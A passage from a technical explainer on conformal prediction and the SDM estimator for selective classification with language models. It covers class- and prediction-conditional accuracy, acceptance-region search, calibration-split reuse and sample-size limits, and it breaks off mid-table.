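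In *Activations*, Schmaltz reports a milder case with no deliberate shift in the data. The task was to label 1,583 film reviews as positive or negative using Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, and a conformal method called APS at the 0.95 level. About 89 percent of the reviews got a single label, and 96 percent of those labels were right. But the classifier labelled only 92 percent of the accepted positive reviews correctly, and only 94 percent of its "negative" labels were right, so it failed both halves of the standard. After Schmaltz added a small trained layer to the model, all four conditional accuracies were 0.98. The conformal guarantee was the same in both cases, and the improvement came from a better classifier.

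*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a score meant to produce more one-label sets, balancing their frequency against average set size. By the formula above, a larger share of one-label sets lowers the maximum error rate among them, but the guarantee is still marginal.

### One threshold for each class

Label-conditional conformal prediction repeats the quantile step within each class. For label c, the developer takes only the calibration cases whose true label is c and finds the threshold ψ_c that about 95 percent of them reach with their score for c. With 199 true statements, for example, the threshold for "true" is the tenth-lowest score for that label. Label c goes into the set for a new case if the case's score for c is at least ψ_c. The guarantee is

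P(c ∈ C(x) | y = c) ≥ α, for every label c

The method doesn't require the new case's label, because it compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold. Jin and Ren describe the general version, Mondrian conformal prediction, in which the developer can group cases by something other than their true label.

This is still coverage, not accuracy. A true statement whose set contains both labels counts as covered, even though the classifier would abstain on it. Schmaltz points out that the two coincide when the scores for all the labels sum to 1 and every threshold is above 1/2, because then no set contains more than one label.

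The class-conditional half of the definition then follows in a few lines. Take the thresholds as fixed and consider the cases of one class. Let r be the share for which the correct label passes. Because no other label can pass at the same time, the classifier accepts all of these and labels them correctly. Let w be the share for which a wrong label passes, so that the classifier accepts them and gets them wrong. It rejects the rest. The accuracy among accepted cases of the class is

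r / (r + w)

Class-conditional accuracy is the share of a class's accepted statements that are accepted with the correct label. It is at least r, the share of all the class's statements that are accepted with the correct label, because the accepted statements can't outnumber the whole class. The label-conditional guarantee makes r at least α. For example, if 955 of 1,000 true statements are accepted as "true", 25 are accepted as "false" and 20 are accepted as neither, r is 0.955 and the class-conditional accuracy is 955/980, or 0.974. With a finite calibration split, r is at least α only on average over splits.

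Because r is at least 0.95, the condition requires the classifier to accept and correctly label at least 95 percent of every class. A classifier that is right on 90 percent of the true statements can't do that, however the developer sets the thresholds. Any classifier that meets the condition is also accurate enough to have little need to abstain. Schmaltz acknowledges that the condition may rarely hold across all the data in a realistic task. The SDM estimator therefore looks for a part of the data where it does hold and answers only there.

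### Why 1/C is too low

*Universal Verification*, the first of Schmaltz's two papers, states this result with a weaker condition. According to its Remark 4.5, the class-conditional accuracies are at least α in expectation if every class threshold is above 1/C and the classifier accepts only cases where exactly one label passes. The argument above applies when there are two labels, because 1/C is then 1/2, but with three or more, several labels can pass together and the result can fail.

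Here is a counterexample with three labels and a target of 0.95. The cases of class 1 come in three kinds:

| Share of class 1 | Scores for labels 1, 2 and 3 | Labels that reach 0.45 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1 and 2 | rejected |
| 15% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | accepted, right |
| 4% | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2 | accepted, wrong |

Classes 2 and 3 follow the same pattern with the labels rotated. In each class, 96 percent of cases score at least 0.45 for their correct label, so every threshold is 0.45, well above 1/3. But the rule rejects most of the covered cases because a second label also passes. It accepts 19 percent of all cases, 15 percent with the correct label and 4 percent with a wrong one, so the accuracy of accepted predictions is 0.79.

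The derivation relies on the answer being correct whenever the correct label passes, which can fail if two labels can pass together. In that case, r is no longer the share of the class that the classifier accepts correctly, and rejecting the cases where two labels pass can remove far more right answers than wrong ones.

*Activations* requires thresholds above 1/2, which fixes the argument for any number of labels. The mistake shouldn't have affected the experiments in either paper, because both search procedures use only thresholds of at least α, which was 0.95.

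### From true labels to predicted labels

The prediction-conditional half needs something more. For two classes, let π be class 1's share of the accepted cases, and let a₀ and a₁ be the two class-conditional accuracies. The accuracy of the label "class 1" is

π a₁ / (π a₁ + (1 − π)(1 − a₀))

If the classes are equally common, π cancels and leaves a₁ / (a₁ + 1 − a₀). If both accuracies are at least α, then 1 − a₀, the share of class 0 that gets the wrong label, is at most 1 − α, so the fraction is at least α. The same argument works for the label "class 0".

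If class 1 is rarer, the guarantee disappears. These are the accuracies of the rarer label when both class-conditional accuracies are exactly 0.95:

| Rarer class's share of the accepted set | Accuracy of that label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.16 |

With two labels, class-conditional accuracy of 0.95 guarantees prediction-conditional accuracy of 0.95 only when the classes are equally common among accepted cases. An unbalanced set can still reach 0.95 prediction-conditional accuracy, but only if the classifier does better than its class-conditional guarantee. With more than two labels, equally common classes aren't enough, because errors from all the other classes can land on the same label. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 0.90 for three equally common classes and to 0.68 for ten.

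Balancing the calibration split doesn't balance the accepted set. In one of Schmaltz's experiments, true and false statements each made up half of the calibration split, but the SDM estimator accepted 38 percent of the false statements and only 24 percent of the true ones. At those rates, class-conditional accuracies of 0.95 would guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.92 among accepted predictions of "true". The measured accuracy of 0.99 exceeded the 0.95 target, but not because of the class-conditional theorem.

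Schmaltz's *Activations* describes the control of class-conditional accuracy as principled, but the prediction-conditional estimates only as "empirically-robust". The second half of the standard depends on accepted cases having an SDM score of at least 0.95 and on that score being trustworthy, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How far a guarantee can narrow

A person who reads one answer would like a guarantee for that answer. Barber and colleagues study how close a method can come to this without assumptions about the distribution of the data. The ideal is conditional coverage:

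P(y ∈ C(x) | x) ≥ α, for almost every input x

They restate an earlier result showing that this is unattainable. If inputs vary continuously and the outcome is a number, any method that has this property for every possible distribution must return ranges of infinite expected length. The calibration split will almost never contain the same input twice, so it can't rule out that the outcome behaves differently at one particular input.

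A weaker aim would be 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5 percent coverage overall, because a miss rate above 5 percent in a group of that size would by itself push the overall miss rate above 0.5 percent. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this, as measured by the length of its ranges. For a classifier, 99.5 percent coverage generally means more sets with several labels, and so more abstentions.

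*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of the conditional mean. When the label is 0 or 1, that mean is the probability that the label is 1. A calibration split alone therefore can't prove that a score of 0.97 is correct for a particular statement.

Guarantees are possible for a fixed list of groups, such as the 2C groups in Schmaltz's definition. A developer who knew that contract law was a difficult topic could also set separate thresholds for legal and geographical statements. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups by giving each case the widest range that any of its groups requires. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, obtain coverage for overlapping groups from a classifier that abstains. They treat an abstention as a set containing both labels, so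 sets that can't be wrong count towards the coverage.

The list of groups can't be too rich for the amount of data. Barber and colleagues consider the groups formed by taking all inputs within some distance of a central point, which is one way to express "cases similar to this one". Suppose there are n labelled cases and each input consists of d numbers. If d is at least 2n + 1, they prove that a method can again do no better than the crude solution. (This version of the theorem requires coverage under exchangeability, a slightly stronger demand.) Schmaltz's experiments with Phi-3.5 represent each text by 6,144 numbers, so the negative result applies there with fewer than about 3,000 labelled cases. Useful guarantees for such groups become possible with far more data than dimensions.

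### Coverage after selection

Between an average over everyone and a promise to each individual lies the group that matters most to a selective classifier, the cases it chose to answer. Jin and Ren define selection-conditional coverage as

P(y ∈ C(x) | the rule selects x) ≥ α

Ordinary conformal sets lack this property because selection breaks exchangeability. A test case that the rule picked for its high score is no longer comparable with a calibration split that includes low scores.

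Their method, JOMI, restores the comparison by discarding part of the calibration split. For each selected test case, it swaps each calibration case in turn with the test case and checks whether the rule would still have selected the case now in the test position. The calibration cases that pass form a reference set, and the quantile step uses only these. If the rule uses the calibration labels, JOMI repeats the check for every label the test case might have. For a score threshold fixed in advance, the reference set is the calibration cases that clear the threshold. Jin and Ren prove selection-conditional coverage for any selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration data. If no values of V tie, the coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(1 + the size of the reference set), which is one percentage point for a reference set of 99.

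One of their selection rules, which is close to the problem here, selects the cases whose preliminary conformal set contains exactly one of two labels. JOMI then builds a second set for each selected case. In the example with 400 single answers and 50 errors, the second sets have to contain the correct label for 380 of the 400 cases. JOMI could achieve this by returning both labels for 200 cases, including 30 of the 50 errors. That would leave 200 single answers with 20 errors, an accuracy of 0.90. Coverage among the selected cases would be 0.95, so a user who wanted one label would still face a gap between coverage and accuracy, though a smaller one than before. Selection-conditional coverage equals accuracy only if every set built after selection contains exactly one label.

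The proof also requires that the order of the calibration data doesn't matter, which is often false when cases arrive one after another. For example, a system might relax its threshold after a run of correct answers. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows in a two-class simulation that selection also invalidates the usual conformal sets in this setting. Sale and Ramdas, in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025), tested existing ways to choose the calibration cases for such systems. In their main simulation, all but one failed to keep the error rate among selected cases at the intended level. Their new strategies guarantee this, but only for selection rules that depend on the current input and past selection decisions.

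*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) removes that restriction. Its method shuffles the past cases and the new one together many times, keeps the shuffles in which the rule would have selected the last case, and compares the new case with those last cases. Under exchangeability, this gives selection-conditional coverage for any selection rule, any model, and any number of shuffles. However, the system has to rerun the selection rule for each shuffle and each possible label, which is manageable with two labels.

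These results matter for the SDM estimator because the region where it answers is itself selected. Schmaltz's procedure tries smaller and smaller parts of the calibration split and stops at the first one where every class threshold reaches 0.95. Where the region begins therefore depends partly on the calibration labels, and a lucky draw can make the search stop too early. The split was also used earlier to help choose the model, whereas Jin and Ren's proof takes the model as fixed beforehand. The derivation with r and w is exact for a region and thresholds chosen independently of the data used to test them. For a region found by search, Schmaltz claims only that it "approximately fulfills" the assumptions.

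## How is a 0.95 acceptance rule built in practice?

The SDM estimator identifies the part of the data where it can be trusted and abstains everywhere else. It does this by measuring how closely each case resembles training data that the model classified correctly. *Activations* (Schmaltz, *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) describes the current version of the method.

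### A small network on a frozen model

The developer keeps the language model's parameters unchanged. They give the model a statement, ask whether it is true, and instruct it to begin its response with "Yes" or "No". At each position in the text, the model's final layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Schmaltz takes the hidden state from which the model would generate its answer and joins it to the average of the hidden states over all positions. For Phi-3.5, this gives the 6,144 numbers mentioned in the previous section.

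A small network, the exemplar adaptor, compresses the language model's hidden states into 1,000 numbers. Formally it is a convolutional network, but each of its 1,000 filters spans the whole input and returns a single number. A last linear layer turns these numbers into one score per label. The label with the highest score is the prediction, which replaces the language model's own "Yes" or "No". The adaptor has about 6 million parameters, against 3.8 billion in Phi-3.5, and the developer can compute the hidden states once and store them, so training takes little compute.

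The 1,000 numbers also give each text a position. Two texts are close if the straight-line distance between their positions is small, and the estimator uses these distances to compare new cases with the training data.

### Similarity, Distance and Magnitude

Suppose the adaptor labels a new statement "true". The estimator sorts the training statements by distance from the new statement. Starting with the nearest, it counts those that are true and that the adaptor also labels "true", and stops at the first that fails either condition. This count is the Similarity, q. For example, if the first three training statements meet both conditions and the fourth is false, q is 3.

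Long runs of passing neighbours are hard to get. If each neighbour passed independently with a probability of 0.99, a run of 95 or more would occur 38 percent of the time, and at 0.95 it would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Real neighbours aren't independent, because texts that lie close together tend to be right or wrong together. But a single mislabelled training statement cuts q to 0 for every new case that has it as its nearest neighbour.

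Similarity depends only on the order of the neighbours, so a statement unlike anything in the training data may still have a long run of matching neighbours. The second measure, Distance, corrects for this. The estimator measures the distance from the new case to its nearest training case. Then, for each true label, it finds the share of calibration cases with that label that are farther from their nearest training case, leaving out those with q = 0. Distance, d, is the smallest of these shares. If 10 percent of the true calibration statements and 40 percent of the false ones are farther out than the new case, d is 0.1. If the new case is farther out than every calibration case with any one label, d is 0.

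The name is confusing because a high d means the case is close. Since d is a quantile, ordinary cases don't have values near 1. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration split, at least about half in each class will have a d below 0.5, and at least about a tenth will be below 0.1.

Magnitude is the adaptor's raw score for the predicted label, which an ordinary classifier would use alone.

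### The activation formula

Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The SDM activation replaces e with 2 + q and multiplies each score by d. For a case with raw scores z′, the value for label i is

SDM(z′)ᵢ = (2 + q)^(d · z′ᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d · z′_c), summed over all labels c

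Setting q to e − 2 and d to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The probabilities move further apart with a long run of matching neighbours, and closer together when the input is far from the training data.

Suppose the adaptor gives "true" a raw score of 2 and "false" a raw score of 0. Softmax gives "true" a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, regardless of the nearby training data. With q = 98 and d = 1, the SDM activation gives 100² / (100² + 1), or 0.9999. With d = 0.1, it gives 100^0.2 / (100^0.2 + 1), or 0.72. With d = 0, both labels get 0.5.

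The adaptor has to be trained with this formula. It uses softmax in the first epoch, or pass through the training data. After each epoch, the estimator recalculates q and d for every training case, excluding the case itself from its neighbours. The adaptor can't adjust q and d directly by gradient descent, so they limit overconfident scores.

The loss is the negative logarithm, to the base 2 + q, of the correct label's probability. With natural logarithms, mistakes among dense, uniform neighbours would dominate training. For example, if the raw scores are (2, 0), d = 1, and the label with the score of 0 is correct, the loss with natural logarithms is 9.2 when q is 98 and 1.6 when q is 0. With base 2 + q, the losses are 2.0 and 2.3.

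Schmaltz runs the reshuffled training described in the first section ten times, each time from new random parameters. Schmaltz then uses the calibration loss, balanced across classes, to choose which epoch to keep from each run and which of the ten models to keep.

### The region score and the acceptance rule

The simplest rule would be to accept every case with an SDM score of at least 0.95. Schmaltz (2026) explains in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* that this isn't enough, because the score can still be too high for a case with few matching neighbours if the raw scores spike on unusual data. For example, with q = 0, d = 1 and raw scores of 6 and 0, the SDM score is 64/65, or about 0.985, even though the nearest training case was misclassified or had a different label.

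The estimator therefore calculates a second number, the region score:

q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^SDM(z′)_ŷ)

The exponent is the SDM score for the predicted label ŷ. The minimum keeps q′ at 0 whenever q is 0. Otherwise q′ is close to q for a confident prediction and much lower for an unconfident one.

The classifier answers if two conditions hold. The region score must be at least a minimum, q′_min, and the SDM score must be at least the threshold ψ for the predicted label. Both come from the calibration split. In one of Schmaltz's experiments, with Phi-3.5 and the true and false statements, q′_min was 95.0. Here is how that minimum would treat several cases with raw scores of 2 and 0:

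| q | d | SDM score | q′ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 0.9999 | 98 | accepted |
| 98 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 27 | rejected |
| 98 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 | rejected |
| 40 | 1 | 0.9994 | 40 | rejected |

The first row assumes that the threshold for "true" is no higher than 0.9999. Although the case in the last row scores above 0.999, the classifier rejects it because its run of matching neighbours ends after 40.

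The value of q determines which condition is stricter. At q = 98, a case needs an SDM score of about 0.989 to bring q′ up to 95. At q = 1,000, a score of 0.66 would be enough, so the stricter condition is the threshold ψ, which is never below 0.95 at this target.

### Searching for the boundary

The search for q′_min runs after training, when the adaptor's parameters are final:

1. Calculate q′ and the SDM scores for every calibration case, and sort the positive values of q′ from lowest to highest.
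2. Take the lowest value as a trial boundary and keep only the calibration cases at or above it.
3. For each true label, find the score that about 95 percent of the remaining cases reach for that label. These are the class thresholds ψ.
4. If every threshold is at least 0.95, stop. Otherwise move the boundary up to the next value of q′ and repeat from step 3 with the cases that are left.

With invented figures for 1,000 calibration statements, part of the search might look like this:

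| Trial boundary | Statements left | Threshold for "false" | Threshold for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 610 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 400 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 95 | 330 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The low thresholds in the first row mean that the adaptor mislabels at least about 5 percent of each class. With two labels, the correct one scores below 0.5 only when the other scores higher. Raising the boundary removes the cases with few matching neighbours, and the thresholds rise. The search stops at 95, and Schmaltz calls the cases the rule then accepts the high-reliability region.

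The thresholds themselves reject few cases. By construction, about 95 percent of each class's calibration cases at or above the boundary on q′ reach the threshold for their correct label, and the rest are either rejected or misclassified. Most abstentions therefore come from the boundary.

The conformal argument in the previous section needs only thresholds above 1/2. Schmaltz requires them to be at least the target, so that every accepted case also has an SDM score of at least 0.95. This is meant to satisfy the prediction-conditional half of the standard.

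The algorithm sets no minimum number of cases per class. The conformal formula needs at least 19 cases to give a finite threshold at 0.95, but a class with ten cases left could pass this search if all ten scored above 0.95.

These are the results on the calibration splits for two tasks and two language models, Phi-3.5 and the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x7B. The last two columns compare the full rule with the simpler rule of accepting any SDM score at or above the target:

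| Task and model | Target | Accuracy with no abstentions | q′_min | Accepted, full rule | Accepted, score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Phi-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 52.2 | 69% | 81% |
| Film reviews, Mixtral | 0.95 | 0.96 | 63.0 | 74% | 90% |
| Statements, Phi-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95.0 | 31% | 60% |
| Statements, Mixtral | 0.95 | 0.91 | none | 0% | 73% |
| Statements, Mixtral | 0.94 | 0.91 | 134.0 | 46% | 74% |

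Schmaltz observes that q′_min tends to rise as accuracy falls. Its values can't be compared directly across models or training set sizes, because the usual length of a run depends on both. For example, Mixtral's minimum of 134 at the 0.94 target is higher than Phi-3.5's 95 at the 0.95 target, yet Mixtral accepts more of the statements.

### When the search finds no region

If no boundary brings every threshold up to the target, the search returns a q′_min of infinity and the classifier rejects everything. Schmaltz reads this as a sign that the model is too weak, or the data insufficient, for reliable estimates at that target. The developer can then collect more or better data, use a stronger model or lower the target.

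The outcome is a useful warning because it comes before deployment and doesn't need test data. A classifier that accepts every prediction with a softmax score of at least 0.95 gives no warning, even if its scores are badly inflated.

But an accepted set can meet the standard even when the search fails, as Mixtral's results on the statements show, at least on the calibration split. Accepting every SDM score of 0.95 or more gave conditional accuracies between 0.95 and 0.97 for both true labels and both predicted labels, with 73 percent of cases accepted. That is index-conditional calibration on those data, to two decimal places. The search failed because it requires a region where 95 percent of each class gets both the correct label and a high score for it. A class fails this test if 90 percent of its cases score highly for the correct label and the other 10 percent get low scores, even though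 a classifier could abstain on that 10 percent.

A small reduction in the target can also take the search from finding no acceptance region to finding a large one. Lowering the target from 0.95 to 0.94 raised Mixtral's acceptance rate from zero to 46 percent, with an accuracy of 0.99 among the accepted calibration cases. The search uses the target both as the share of each class that must reach the threshold and as the lowest threshold allowed, so lowering it relaxes both requirements.

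Whether an estimator finds a region also depends on how well the adaptor can tell the labels apart, which is different from how well the language model performs its task. The clearest evidence is in *Supervised Fine-tuning*, where Schmaltz had two small language models put the last three words of a sentence in the right order. An estimator then classified each answer as correct or incorrect, with a target of 0.99. Before any fine-tuning, one of the models, Gemma-4-E2B, solved about 0.2 percent of the Wikipedia problems. Its estimators still found regions and accepted 63 percent of its answers, almost all of which they confidently identified as mistakes. Models fine-tuned on correct answers alone solved at least 90 percent of the same problems, but only 2 of their 24 estimators found a region. A plausible explanation is that a good model's remaining mistakes look very much like correct answers.

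*Activations* describes one way to use the rejected cases. The developer runs the search at a series of decreasing targets, such as 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and removes the accepted calibration cases each time the search finds a region. A new case belongs to the highest-target region whose conditions it meets. Schmaltz had considered a related search in *Universal Verification* that lowers the target until it succeeds, but left it out because people usually set the target for reasons outside the development of the model. That objection still applies if the developer reports only the highest target that happened to work.

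### How the first version differed

The estimator in *Universal Verification* has the same three ingredients and the same kind of search, with several layers of correction between the two. It also picks the epoch and the model by the highest median q on the calibration split (balanced across classes) instead of by the loss.

The first correction rescales the SDM score. For each label, Schmaltz compares the new case's score with the scores of calibration cases whose true label matches. If the score for "true" is higher than the scores of 90 percent of the true calibration statements, its quantile is 0.9. The first version's region score, q̃, is the predicted label's quantile multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 + q. A small linear layer then turns the quantiles into new probabilities. It has one weight for each pair of labels, so four weights for two labels, and the developer fits them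 to the calibration split.

The second correction allows for small samples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a distribution observed in n independent cases is likely to lie from the true one. The margin is

ε = √(ln(2 / (1 − α)) / 2n)

At a target of 0.95, ε is about 0.07 for 400 cases and 0.19 for 50. The estimator lowers the predicted label's quantile by ε, raises those of the other labels by the same amount, and uses the resulting lower probability. Schmaltz sets n to the number of calibration cases in the class that have a q̃ no higher than the new case's. A case with a high q̃ therefore gets a large effective sample, even if few calibration cases resemble it. Schmaltz explicitly states this as an assumption. The inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance, but this n varies with the case.

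The third correction accounts for random variation between training runs. Each of the ten runs produces its own minimum for q̃, and the spread of these minimums shows how much they depend on the random split and starting parameters. Schmaltz measures the spread by the median absolute deviation and models the minimum as a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Taking its 95th percentile raises the chosen model's minimum by 6.3 times the spread. If the minimum were 3.0 and the spread 0.1, the corrected minimum would be 3.63. A case with the highest possible quantile would then need a run of 36 matching neighbours instead of 19. A similar offset lowers the probabilities. The corrections make the rule stricter, but ten values are too few to check whether a Cauchy distribution fits, and the runs reuse the same labelled data.

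*Activations* drops the fitted rescaling layer and the Cauchy offsets. It keeps the sample-size margin in an appendix, but applies it to d instead of the score quantiles. Schmaltz recommends the margin for applications but leaves it out of the main experiments. The published code can also combine all ten models, accepting a case only if every model predicts the same label and every model accepts it. This accounts for randomness in training without assuming a distribution, but it requires more computation and presumably leads to more abstentions.

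### Which parts have a proof

The conformal argument in the previous section supports the class-conditional half of the standard more firmly than the other half, although Schmaltz claims only an approximate fit to the argument's assumptions.

The calibration split has several jobs before anyone uses it to vouch for the accepted answers:

- it chooses the epoch within each training run
- it chooses one model from the ten runs
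- it supplies the distances that define d
- it sets the boundary q′_min and the class thresholds

Choosing models and boundaries on the calibration split favours those that happen to suit it, so its cases are no longer exchangeable with new ones. Calculating d adds a smaller asymmetry, because the distribution used includes each calibration case's own distance but not a new case's.

Choosing the best-scoring model probably biases its measured accuracy only modestly. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 0.90 and each was measured on its own 3,000 calibration cases, roughly the number available for the statements, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.8 percentage points more accurate than it is. Choosing by loss instead of accuracy changes the exact figure but not its rough size. The bias could be larger for the boundary, because the search for it examines many candidates and has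 fewer cases left as it proceeds.

A developer with enough data could avoid most of this by fixing the model, the distance distributions and the boundary on one set of labelled cases and calculating the class thresholds on a second set. Whether a case is above the boundary depends only on its input, so new cases above the boundary would still be exchangeable with the calibration cases above it in the second set. However, each step would have a smaller sample, and the new thresholds might fall below 1/2, in which case the argument would no longer apply.

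The prediction-conditional half has no comparable theorem. Schmaltz calls the SDM score an "empirically-motivated" quantity, and nothing in the formula guarantees that a score of 0.95 means 95 percent accuracy. If the base were √(2 + q), every case would keep its place in the ranking, but a two-label score of 0.96 would become 0.83. Training pushes the scores towards the frequencies observed in the training data, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes, but the current version has no later step that fits the scores to the calibration labels. On the calibration splits in the table above, the scores were, if anything, conservative. In three of the four combinations of task and model, cases scored 0.95 or more had conditional accuracies of 0.98 or 0.99.

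Schmaltz also checked how much the result depends on the adaptor's learned positions by matching cases on the frozen hidden states instead. The estimator still met the target, though it accepted fewer cases on most of the datasets. This is reassuring about the adaptor's training, but it doesn't address the reuse of the calibration split.

### Who has tested it

All of this evidence comes from the method's author, Schmaltz, and apparently no independent group has published a replication. The experiments in *Universal Verification* used language models from a data-analysis program made by Schmaltz's company, Reexpress AI, while *Activations* uses Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, which anyone can download. Schmaltz has also released the code, so a replication would be fairly easy to attempt.

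It would be most useful to know how much the results vary between runs. The conference's reporting form includes a question about whether a paper gives error bars or summary statistics and whether a result comes from a single run. Schmaltz (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, answered yes, but pointed to the choice of accuracy measure and the appendix on sample size, neither of which shows variation between runs. The main results in *Activations* are for one selected model per task and language model. *Supervised Fine-tuning* does better, reporting averages over six independently trained and calibrated estimators for each language model. In the one case where only some of the six found a region, two did and four did not, on the same task with the same language model, so whether a developer gets a usable 0.99 rule can depend on the random seed.

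## How much does a finite number of accepted cases show?

Random seeds make results vary between training runs, but results also vary by chance when the model is fixed. The calibration split is a sample, so the finished rule's true accuracy depends on which cases are in that split. The test set is also a sample, so the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy. A larger test set measures the rule's accuracy more precisely but doesn't improve it.

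### The draw of the calibration split

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration splits, and a developer has only one split. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the guarantee need not hold for that split.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the size of the possible error. Suppose n calibration cases determine a threshold, and the threshold is the ℓ-th lowest of their scores, where ℓ is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded down. If no scores tie, coverage on new data from the same distribution follows a Beta distribution:

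coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − ℓ, ℓ)

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the model doesn't matter because the method uses only the ranks of the scores. Replacing each calibration score with the share of all possible cases that score lower gives n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The miss rate on new cases is the ℓ-th lowest of these numbers. Vovk traces this result to statistical work on tolerance regions in the 1940s.

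The standard deviation is √(ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))). At a target of 0.95:

| Calibration cases (n) | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of splits | Chance of coverage below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.854 to 0.997 | 38% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 0.027 | 0.909 to 0.993 | 28% |
| 200 | 0.950 | 0.015 | 0.923 to 0.973 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.007 | 0.938 to 0.961 | 48% |

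More data makes a shortfall smaller but no less likely, because the method is designed to give 0.95 coverage on average. The chance of a shortfall is lowest with 50 cases only because the ranks are coarse. The second-lowest score gives average coverage of 0.961, and the third-lowest would give 0.941, which is below the target, so the method has to use the second-lowest.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. When each class has its own threshold, n is the number of cases in that class, and the SDM estimator counts only those at or above the boundary q′_min. A calibration split of several thousand cases can easily include only 50 that count for a rare class, which makes the standard deviation about four times as large as with 1,000. Vovk advises against letting a typical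 category fall below about 100 cases.

Low coverage doesn't always mean low accuracy, since class-conditional accuracy is at least as high as coverage when every threshold is above 1/2.

A developer can also choose a threshold that reaches the target coverage on nearly every split. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose such a guarantee for engineering models, where data on one region of an aircraft may be sparse. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the Beta distribution to find the least strict threshold with, say, a 95 percent chance of reaching the target. With 1,000 cases, this is the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th, and average coverage rises to 0.961. In the SDM estimator, this lower threshold would still have to be at least 0.95, so the search would tend to end at a higher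 boundary and accept fewer cases.

With fewer than 59 accepted cases, any calibration score used as the threshold leaves more than a 5 percent chance that coverage falls below 0.95. The most cautious choice is the lowest score, and with n cases its coverage falls below 0.95 with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 7.7 percent for 50 cases. Guaranteeing coverage of at least 0.95 on average takes only 19 cases.

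### The draw of the test set

Once the rule is final, the number of right answers among n accepted test cases follows a binomial distribution, provided the cases are independent. If k answers were right, the 95 percent lower limit on the true accuracy is the value p for which k or more right answers would have a probability of 5 percent:

Σ (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from k to n

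This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, and Geifman and El-Yaniv calculate their bound on the error rate the same way. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as by far the most widely used exact interval. "Exact" means that the confidence level holds at every sample size, although the interval is often wider than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred cases. The approximation is at its worst when the classifier makes no mistakes, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00.

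If all n answers were right, only one term of the sum remains:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

The lower limit reaches 0.95 only if n is at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 accepted cases without an error. With 32 right out of 32, the lower limit is only 0.911. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 would produce that result 19 percent of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 0.93 would produce it 10 percent of the time.

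Each error raises the number required:

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to show at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

These limits are one-sided. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided interval, which allows 2.5 percent at each end. With that interval, it takes 72 cases without an error to reach a lower limit of 0.95, and 32 correct out of 32 gives a lower limit of only 0.89.

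The 95 percent target is the share of accepted answers that should be correct. The 95 percent confidence level means that if many developers each drew a fresh test set and calculated a lower limit on accuracy, at least 95 percent of those limits would be at or below the true accuracy. The target and the confidence level can be set separately. Showing an accuracy of at least 0.95 with 99 percent confidence takes 90 error-free cases, and showing at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence takes 299.

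Small tests also fail good classifiers. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.98 gets all 59 of 59 cases right only 30 percent of the time. If the developer collects 336 cases and allows ten errors, the same classifier passes about 92 percent of the time.

The binomial calculation requires test cases that played no part in choosing the rule. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the 50th-lowest of 1,000 calibration scores. Exactly 951 of those cases then reach it, whatever the true coverage, so the count provides no evidence about coverage. Zwart recommends fixing the rule on the calibration split and measuring it on a separate "audit" split. The test cases may also not be independent of one another. If 59 statements differ only in the city name, the classifier may get nearly all of them right or wrong together.

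The two kinds of chance combine in a measured coverage figure. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that the number of covered cases in a test batch follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success rate is itself drawn from the Beta distribution. These are the resulting standard deviations of measured coverage at a target of 0.95:

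| | 50 test cases | 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
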